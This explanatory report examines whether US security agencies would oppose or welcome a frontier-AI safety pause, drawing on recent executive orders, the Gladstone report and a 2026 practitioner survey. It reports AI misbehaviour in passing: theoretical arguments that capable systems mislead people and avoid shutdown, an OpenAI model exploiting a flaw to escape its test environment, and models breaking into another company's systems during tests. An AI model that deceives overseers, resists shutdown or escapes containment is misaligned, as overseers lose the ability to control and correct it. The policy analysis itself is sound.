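# National-security grounds on which governments might welcome an AI safety pause

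## Why would security agencies oppose an AI pause, and what would count against that view?

An AI safety pause is a temporary stop to the training, internal use or release of an AI model because continuing looks dangerous. A company can pause alone, several can pause together, and a government can request or impose a pause. The most important pauses involve frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time and which only a few companies build. Whoever pauses usually gives a reason, called the triggering finding, such as a test result, an incident or intelligence.

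If a company stops training, it halts the computation in which a model learns, but existing models stay in use. If it stops internal use, its own staff and automated agents no longer run the model. If it stops release, customers wait for a new model or lose access to one they already have. For a defence ministry, a training pause would change nothing this month, though it might mean going without a better model next year. Withdrawing a model already in service could break a system that soldiers or analysts are using that day.

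### The backlash thesis

A common prediction, known as the backlash thesis, is that if a leading AI lab pauses for safety reasons, security officials will see rival labs at home and developers in China carrying on and conclude that the pause is helping China gain ground. They will then move contracts, access and political favour to companies that did not stop. If each of these steps happens, the pause defeats itself, because the work passes to less cautious firms and every other lab learns that pausing means losing government support.

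The thesis takes the lab's pause as given and makes empirical claims about how officials behave. Speeches, testimony and surveys are evidence of what officials conclude, and contract awards and cancellations are evidence of how they act on it. The thesis requires only that officials believe China gains from a pause. Whether China really gains is a separate and harder factual question, because it depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, how much they can copy and how long the pause lasts. Whether officials would be right to put the lead over China above the danger is a question of values, which evidence about their behaviour cannot settle.

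Each link can also fail without the others. An official may think a pause helps China and keep the contract anyway because the product is good. He may also drop a company soon after a pause for another reason, such as a quarrel about terms of use, so the timing alone would prove little. An official who fears China could also respond in ways other than backing the lab's rivals, such as pressing Beijing for a matching stop or tightening export controls on chips so that the American lead outlasts the pause. Evidence against the thesis would therefore include contracts that continue after a pause, officials who back a stop once they know the finding that prompted it, and, most damaging, a government that demands the stop itself.

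John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, made an early official version of the argument at an intelligence conference in St. Louis on 24 May 2023. That March, an open letter had called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Sherman acknowledged the calls for a six-month break and replied, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." He said that pausing risked ceding the lead to China or Russia.

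Sherman flatly refused, and he was a Biden administration official, so this reasoning is not confined to one party. But his answer supports the backlash thesis less than it seems to. The letter expressed a general worry and cited no particular test result or incident for him to judge. It was about training at the most advanced labs, whereas he was answering for his own department, where auditors had counted at least 685 AI projects by early 2021, some of them for vehicle navigation, targeting and maintenance. He also threatened no company. His answer does show that, without a specific danger to consider, a senior security official's default was to cite the AI race.

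Under President Trump that default became written policy. His executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was directed mainly against state AI laws. In it he tied American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains", and wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June 2026, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first.

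Trump does not mention pauses in NSPM-11, but two of its policies bear directly on them. Security agencies are to get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". And no company may keep the ability to disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring highlighted this clause for its clients a week later, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

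On paper, the government can move contracts away from a lab that pauses, but how far that power reaches depends on the kind of pause. Withdrawing a model from military users would conflict with the rule against disabling systems in service. Holding back a new model from everyone would be in tension with the "without delay" policy, though a single delay is hardly a repeated pattern. Stopping a training run would breach neither policy, read plainly. In the memorandum, Trump also complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to bring in models from several. Having several vendors makes a pausing lab easier to replace, but it also means that one lab's pause does the Pentagon less harm, which gives officials less reason to be angry.

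### The threat reading and the lost-advantage reading

An official can judge that a triggering finding shows a danger to the country that stopping would reduce (the threat reading). Or the official can judge that stopping would mainly make the country lose a lead over its adversaries (the lost-advantage reading).

A security official can accept that an AI model is dangerous and still doubt that one company's pause would reduce the danger. Suppose a lab finds that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and stops the release. The official may believe the finding but object to the stop because he expects a Chinese lab to have the same ability within months and thinks American utilities need the model now to find their own weak points. Much of the disagreement about pauses is over whether one company's stop makes the danger smaller.

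The Trump administration's main order on frontier models follows this pattern. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national-security problems. His remedy was largely to deploy more of it, with tools and, where appropriate, frontier models for agencies and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that federal policy appears to have moved from AI safety, meaning building human values into models, to AI security, meaning protecting systems from outside attack. A lab that explained its pause in terms of AI safety would probably find fewer people willing to listen.

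NSPM-11 also contains support for the other side. In it, Trump required that AI systems in national-security use be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Evidence that a model evades its operators' control is therefore evidence that it fails the government's own standard. An official could defend a pause on those grounds without borrowing the language of AI safety campaigners.

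### What "welcome" can mean

Governments can be glad of a pause to very different degrees. The scale below runs from the least involvement to the most.

| Degree of welcome | What officials do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating | Accept the pause and leave the company alone | Contracts continue; nobody retaliates |
| Using the time | Test the model, patch systems or prepare defences during the pause | Staff, money and test results |
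| Endorsing | State publicly that the stop was right | A statement from someone with authority |
| Asking for it | Request a stop that the company had not chosen | A letter, a call or a reported meeting |
| Ordering it | Compel the stop | A legal instrument or a binding directive |

The scale measures how fully a government adopts the pause as its own. It does not measure sincerity or the resources committed, since a speech endorsing a pause takes few resources, while an agency that quietly spends three weeks patching its networks commits far more. Tolerance is the hardest degree to interpret, because silence may mean approval, indifference or ignorance. The kind of pause also matters, since a government may order a company to withdraw a released model and still be appalled at the idea of a halt to training. The Congressional Research Service records an order of the first kind, in which the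 administration required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. This involves a pause only if the developer delays the model to give officials that time, rather than simply handing it over a month early. Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so an official who wanted to order a stop would have to find the power elsewhere.

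### The agencies and their missions

No single "security establishment" decides how Washington receives a pause. Six bodies or groups of bodies matter most:

- The Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, deters and fights wars. The office of its technology chief, Emil Michael, works to keep American forces technologically superior, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.
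- The intelligence agencies collect and analyse information about foreign threats, under the coordination of the Director of National Intelligence. NSPM-11 adds foreign AI to their priorities.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, controls exports of technology with military uses, including advanced AI chips.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs.
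- The nuclear-weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design warheads and vouch for the safety and reliability of the stockpile on behalf of the Energy Department.
- The government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates advanced models for safety and capability.

An agency responsible for defence and one responsible for winning may interpret the same finding in opposite ways. CISA is accountable for protecting hospitals whose records a new model could expose and gains little from the model's prestige, while a Pentagon technology office is accountable for any gap between American and Chinese forces. Several agencies have both responsibilities. The National Security Agency, which is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency, breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's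 most sensitive ones. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also decides which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". The Energy Department also has both roles. Its laboratories guard some of the most dangerous knowledge in the country, and NSPM-11 tasks the department with applying AI to national-security missions through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

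The testing centre has the clearest duty to look for danger but the least influence. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report of November 2026, the centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head at the time. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), based on the same Associated Press report, adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If its staff found grounds for a pause, the public might not hear of it.

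Since October 2026 a White House task force has sat above these bodies. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes cybersecurity, threats to the water supply, the dangers of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its brief therefore has room for both readings. Clayton himself first emphasized the race, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the "risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* (2026).

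### Two uses of "superintelligence"

The task force's name can mislead because "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use the word for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system is known to exist, and many advocates of a pause want above all to prevent or delay one. Trump added the second meaning on 29 September 2026 with an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers.

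The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to the full text that Hindustan Times printed under *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts meets this definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Older documents, including NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409, still use the term AI.

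Trump's reasons for replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" were largely about image. He had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term makes official attitudes to a pause easy to misread. When Trump charged the new task force with making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", he was talking about AI in general, as his order defines the term. He had not announced a plan to build machines beyond human ability, and an official who repeats the phrase is not necessarily rejecting a pause on building them.

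## What did the Gladstone report tell the State Department?

The Gladstone report recommended that the United States limit by law how powerful a model anyone may train. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had invited bids for a study of the dangers of advanced AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bureau deals with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and it wanted advice on whether to add AI to the threats it covers. Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. The firm delivered its report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

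Edouard and Jeremie Harris, brothers who had earlier run an AI start-up, wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The report drew on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, at cloud providers and safety organisations, and at the frontier labs. In *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with GZERO Media, Jeremie Harris said that the firm also held workshops at which experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US government looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations. The workshops show that people in the security agencies considered the ideas, but not that they endorsed them, since Harris did not say what the experts concluded.

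The Gladstone report states on its first page that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a department official repeated this to CNN. When Egan asked the White House, a spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI.

### Weaponization and loss of control

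Harris and his co-authors sorted the catastrophic dangers into two categories. Weaponization is the use of AI to do mass harm, for instance by finding unknown software flaws to attack, designing a biological weapon or running disinformation on a huge scale. They define loss of control as a system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

The Gladstone report's argument for loss of control was mostly theoretical. As VentureBeat summarised it, a capable system pursuing almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, controls its surroundings and misleads people who might interfere. Gladstone therefore thought that very advanced systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable, and might by default act against people. It also asked staff at frontier labs for private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible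 effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but with estimates this low, that is weak evidence about whether they were accurate.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shared most of the authors' worries but found the evidence thin. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he pointed out that the few alarming quotations, drawn from some 200 conversations, could be the most alarming ones, and asked what share of lab staff thought their employer was unprepared. He did not think the report would persuade an informed sceptic.

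The Gladstone report connected the two categories through proliferation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a foreign service steals them, more people can misuse the model and more people can lose control of it. The report also blamed competition among the labs for pushing companies to spend on capability and neglect safety and security. The proliferation argument was familiar to officials whose job is to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

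### The plan in order

The Gladstone report recommended that the executive branch act first, with measures meant to reduce the danger within one to three years. The executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to track the most advanced work, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to enforce them, and tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. The report also offered a voluntary fallback in case existing law did not allow binding rules. Mowshowitz took this to include a voluntary pause in training at 10²⁶ operations (the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run), and predicted that the major labs would refuse without much stronger evidence.

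Agencies would then use the time gained to train their staff, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and build an indications-and-warnings framework, a list of signs that a crisis is approaching. The government would also fund research on making advanced systems safe and on setting standards for them.

After about four years, a permanent legal regime would take over. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to license the development and deployment of advanced models, and would set civil and criminal liability for harm. Finally, the United States would extend these rules abroad through a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and joint controls with allies on the supply of chips.

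### Limits on training, publication and emergencies

Under the permanent regime, training a model above a certain amount of computation would be illegal, and companies near the frontier would need permission to train or deploy models above a lower threshold. The report left the exact thresholds to the new agency but gave an example with four tiers. Mowshowitz set it out as follows.

| Tier | Computation used in training | Consequence for the developer |
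|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ operations | Free to train and, it seems, to publish the weights |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Must check the model on a standard knowledge test; a score of 70% moves it to tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Must keep the weights secure and unpublished |
| 4 | 10²⁵ and above | May not train the model |

Mowshowitz used an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 2.1×10²⁵ operations, which means the example would have forbidden a model that millions of people were already using. TIME described a more lenient example ceiling, just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. A reader writing as one of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that every figure was an illustration of method and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the largest training run so far at about 4×10²⁶ operations, already forty times the bottom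 of tier 4.

The Gladstone report also recommended that the government "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with possible prison sentences. Edouard Harris explained that a developer cannot take back a published model, which anyone can cheaply retrain for use as a weapon. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy with the worry but asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe.

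In an emergency, the agency could suspend a licence, order a company to switch off particular AI abilities or, in the extreme case, impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified, and ignoring an order to stop could be a crime. These powers would let officials order a pause based on a triggering finding. Mowshowitz said emergency powers should always make people nervous, but he still wanted the government to have something like them.

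### Breakout timelines

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb. Harris and colleagues used a similar measure for AI, the breakout timeline, which is how long an actor would need to train from scratch a system that matches the current state of the art. In their example, regulators aim to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

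A simplified calculation shows how such a target becomes a rule about the size of chip clusters. If training GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ operations, doing it in 18 months (about 47 million seconds) requires about 4.4×10¹⁷ operations per second. If an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, manages 3.3×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a third of its rated speed, about 1,350 of them would be enough. A government that wants 18 months of warning has to find, license or prevent any larger cluster, because one with ten times as many chips could finish in less than two months.

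The same calculation shows why the limit would not last. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a tenth, the 1,350 chips would also finish in under two months, and regulators would have to lower the limit to about 135 chips to keep their 18 months. The Gladstone report anticipated that regulators would revise the thresholds. It also suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

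The 18-month figure would come from the people writing the contingency plans, based on how much notice they needed to prepare. A security planner can accept that reasoning if he thinks that dangerous AI abilities will spread and that defenders need time before they do, even if he doesn't believe that AI is about to escape human control.

### How close this comes to a pause

A legal ceiling on training works much like an open-ended pause in training at the frontier. The agency could raise the ceiling once developers had shown that existing models were safe, and lower it if someone found dangerous abilities in them, just as such a finding would trigger a lab's own pause. The Gladstone report called for the government to use the interval to prepare.

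When one lab pauses alone, its competitors carry on, and the backlash thesis predicts that officials will resent this. Under the Gladstone plan, the government would limit every American developer, so no company would gain by ignoring the danger. Export controls on chips are supposed to slow foreign developers at the same time, and a treaty would later bind them. The report said the limit might "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers". It used the same race that makes officials suspicious of a pause to argue that the government should restrain every developer.

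By Mowshowitz's account, the Gladstone report also accepted that its rules would reduce competitiveness somewhat, but argued that labs should not be free to compete by leaving the public to bear the risk of a catastrophe. It added that stricter security would help the United States, because a rival that steals a model's weights erases the lead. This last point is the most likely to persuade an official who cares mainly about China.

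The plan is weakest on China. Mowshowitz asked why Beijing would sign a treaty that left the United States and its friends in control of the chips, and found no answer in the report. He thought the example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness, though he expected the work to move mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He would have set the ban no lower than 10²⁷ operations, and probably at 10²⁸. The report acknowledged that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so weaken Washington's control of the chip supply.

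The Gladstone report also did not call its proposal a pause. Jeremie Harris, a co-author of the report, complained to VentureBeat about people who "argue for an unrealistic full stop on AI progress", and he told GZERO Media that the question was not how to stop AI development but how to add sensible safeguards. It would be wrong to say he supported a general halt, even though the rules he proposed would have halted the largest training runs at the time.

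### How much weight the report can bear

The State Department's payment shows that a security bureau thought the question worth asking, but not that it agreed with the answer. The department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to its list of threats. Gladstone also had a commercial interest, since one of its recommendations was that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI, a service it sells. In a press release, Gladstone AI (2024) described itself as a for-profit company with mainly government revenue, selling training, AI products and consulting for national security. It also said it had delivered the first GPT-4-powered application to the US Air Force. The brothers were training senior defence officials on generative AI before ChatGPT appeared.

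The same facts give the report some credibility. Limits on frontier training would be an odd recommendation from a firm trying to please the labs or investors, and the firm says it deliberately takes no money from venture capital or donors. Mowshowitz noted that it had no funding from or links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the firm with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI, though he was praising its briefings and did not mention licensing.

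Allen told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to make large training runs illegal "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Federal policy at the time used computing thresholds only to trigger reporting and other requirements. The Gladstone report acknowledged that regulation could prove harmful if human-level AI arrived later than expected. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum, concluded that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation, although the Defense Production Act and export rules might provide some of the authority.

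In June 2024 the firm sent Congress a guide that asked for licensing, liability and protection for whistleblowers, but Congress neither passed the new legislation nor created the agency. The second Trump administration then set out to remove rules. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told agencies to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily hinder[s] AI development or deployment". According to the newsletter AI Central, the administration also removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing centre and dismissed its founding director.

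Part of the Gladstone scheme came back in a different form in 2026, a change that AI Central dates to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 rest on a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities, which the order told security agencies to build. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the government's request, which the Center for American Progress described as formalising government approval of releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reached much the same conclusion from the order against Anthropic mentioned earlier.

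Allen's prediction held for training, where the government has set no ceiling, but a shock did change policy on release. Officials now look at what a finished model can do and act before customers get it. The Gladstone report instead recommended acting on the computation used to train a model, before the model existed, on the grounds that a dangerous model could be stolen or escape control even while unreleased on a lab's servers.

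### The 2025 report on a superintelligence project

Beall left Gladstone in 2024 to start a political action committee called Americans for AI Safety, and the brothers wrote the firm's next major report without him. By then, influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley were calling for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence before China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could work, drawing on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators and former government hackers. It does not recommend for or against the project. The brothers told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that an unredacted copy had circulated in the Trump White House.

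Their most useful claim for judging the backlash thesis is that the lead a pause would supposedly give away does not yet exist. The brothers wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that until the labs were secure "there is no lead for us to lose". People they interviewed described a likely sequence in which an American lab comes close to superintelligence, then China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's remaining work and hands the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. If that is right, a lab that races ahead with poor security is also doing research for Beijing, and the country would lose little if the lab stopped to fix its security.

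That depends on how much theft has happened, and the public evidence is mixed. The brothers relied on lab insiders who said foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. In 2024, Mowshowitz had found it strange that no stolen model had ever turned up. The brothers did learn of one attack in which intruders took intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. By their own account, security at the labs had improved somewhat. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its weaknesses appeared outdated.

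The brothers shifted their argument towards better security and more speed. They called Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage" and warned that care about control had to be weighed against "an imperative for speed". In 2024 the firm had proposed gaining time by limiting everyone, including Americans. Now the brothers suggested gaining it by disrupting rival projects abroad, using new AI abilities as they appeared. But according to Perrigo, they also wanted the project officials responsible for containing AI to be able to block the development of more powerful systems if they judged the risk too high, and cited a test in which an OpenAI model, unprompted, had exploited a flaw to break out of its test environment.

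An official persuaded by the 2025 report might therefore respond to an alarming finding by bringing the work under government control and continuing the training under better security. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told the brothers that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down". In a footnote, they explained that he meant moving the labs' most sensitive research somewhere safer, not closing the labs.

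## What do national-security professionals say about AI risk?

The Gladstone report's few alarming quotations did not show how common such views were. A survey that asks everyone the same questions gives a better idea. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit think tank, published one on 2 September 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, reports 111 national-security practitioners' answers to more than 70 questions about AI.

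The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched the project in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence and that supported the survey. One aim, according to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, was to measure how much risk policymakers would accept when safety conflicts with other goals. The survey is therefore especially relevant to the backlash thesis, which assumes that security officials will accept considerable danger to keep a lead.

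### Who answered, and when

IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 to anyone who finished, and 111 people did, 16 in interviews and the rest online. Because IST sought people with relevant experience instead of sampling at random, its percentages describe these 111 people and can't be generalized to the whole security establishment.

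About 87% of the participants had served in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of those had served for twenty or more. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies, with some overlap. The participants included former under secretaries and retired generals. But 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35% for defence and weapons. Because 85% dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, the results largely leave out national-security professionals who don't work on AI.

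Most questions asked respondents to choose or rank options, or to give a rating. Some asked for a number, such as a probability or a year. Respondents also wrote more than 1,000 answers to optional open questions. They could often say they were unsure.

The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, before officials had a public example of AI agents attacking a real company. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own over the following two weeks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers.

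### Timelines and loss of control

Respondents' median best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for AI well beyond human ability was 2038, though twenty people said this would never happen. In written comments, a vocal minority rejected the whole framing, and some blamed companies for distorting the definitions to attract investment.

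IST also asked respondents how likely AI was to be operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with a median of 33% and the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. Most respondents (87%) put the probability at 10% or more, the figure DiMolfetta (2026) used in his headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*.

IST's own summaries overstated the result. The press release said that 33% of respondents "expected" the scenario, but 33% was the typical probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control, which a typical estimate of one in three does not support.

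Respondents were much less worried about mass death than about loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within fifty years below 1%. Since 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance over a much shorter period, many of them must think that AI could escape control without killing millions. Several described oversight eroding slowly as people hand over tasks, forget how to do them and no longer know what the AI is doing. If a lab paused because a model had evaded its controls, such people might be convinced that something was wrong, but not that the country was in danger.

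A pause also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and 39% were sceptical. Several wrote that the government had no framework for acting on a warning. A smaller group of 42 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, rated their confidence that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the operators had set the system up.

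### The Compton comparison

IST asked respondents to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and to say what chance society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. It compared each respondent's two answers and called the pair a "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

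Respondents answered both questions by choosing a range, such as 1% to under 5%. The following example uses four invented people and invented answers.

| Invented respondent | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired general | 5% to under 10% | 1% to under 5% | Above the limit |
| Intelligence analyst | 1% to under 5% | 1% to under 5% | Same range |
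| Former diplomat | 1% to under 5% | 10% to under 20% | Below the limit |
| Congressional aide | 1% to under 5% | Too uncertain to say | Left out |

Two of the three people counted (67%) are "at or above" their own limit for acceptable danger. But only the general has clearly said that the danger exceeds what he would accept. The analyst might have meant 2% for the danger and 4% for her limit, which would put her below it.

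In the real survey, 56 of the 111 respondents gave both a concrete estimate of the risk and a concrete limit on the risk they would accept. Of those 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. IST combined the first two groups for its main headline, that 61% judged the risk to be at or above the level they found acceptable. That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. About 25 people, less than half of the 56, clearly put the risk above their limit, although a heading in the appendix states that most experts placed the risk "above" their threshold.

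How to treat the ties depends on how the question was worded, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the text, they call the second figure the maximum that society should accept, which makes a tie ambiguous. In a chart caption, they call it the probability at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable. If respondents saw the caption's wording, an analyst whose two figures tie has said that the danger is already too high, so it is fair to add the ties.

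The limits varied widely. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. The 12% who would tolerate at least a one-in-five chance of 10 million deaths for the sake of AI leadership come closest to the officials whom the backlash thesis describes. The people whose limit was below 1% outnumbered them by about three to one.

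A respondent who thinks the risk of catastrophe is higher than he would tolerate might still doubt that a pause at one lab would reduce it much. To use invented numbers again, he might put the risk at 8% and his limit at 5%, but expect a six-month training pause at one American lab to lower the risk only to 7.9%. IST asked how large the risk was and how much was tolerable, but its comparison doesn't cover how much any particular measure would reduce it.

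### Speed, safety and policy

When IST asked respondents directly to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose "balanced". Another 27% leaned towards speed and 2% strongly prioritised it, while 20% leaned towards safety and 12% strongly prioritised it. Retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, wrote in the foreword that the group was "already tilted toward caution". Safety led speed by 32% to 29%, a difference of about three people. The strong preferences are more revealing, since only about two respondents put speed firmly first.

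The Pentagon's official position that year was much closer to those two. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

Respondents were more willing to restrain particular kinds of AI. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination that the leading labs are pursuing. Systems with only one of those qualities each drew 28%, and narrow systems with little autonomy drew 22%. This comes close to a judgement against the labs' current direction, but it does not show that respondents wanted that work stopped. On military uses, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% backed a ban on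 lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Neither limit would prevent a company from training larger models.

Respondents rated testing and evaluation the most effective measure for reducing catastrophic risk, followed by technical safeguards. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report 79% for testing and 74% for safeguards in one place but 74% and 69% in another, and do not explain the difference. International coordination came last, at 44%, yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and only 10% opposed them. Respondents may think such agreements are worth seeking but doubt that they will work, and some raised enforcement problems in their comments.

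Specialists also answered questions on their own fields:

- In the cybersecurity group, 90% rated AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a high or critical risk. A majority, 57%, expected AI to favour attackers at first, though 81% thought every defensive ability would very likely improve, so the same model could look like a weapon and a remedy. As for regulation, 93% chose some kind of standard. The press release called this support for "mandatory regulations", but only 26% picked mandatory federal rules across all sectors.
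- Twenty-five people, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered on biological and chemical weapons. A third said that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. They disagreed about how much this matters in practice, because some thought that growing and spreading a pathogen is far harder than designing one.

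### The missing question about a pause

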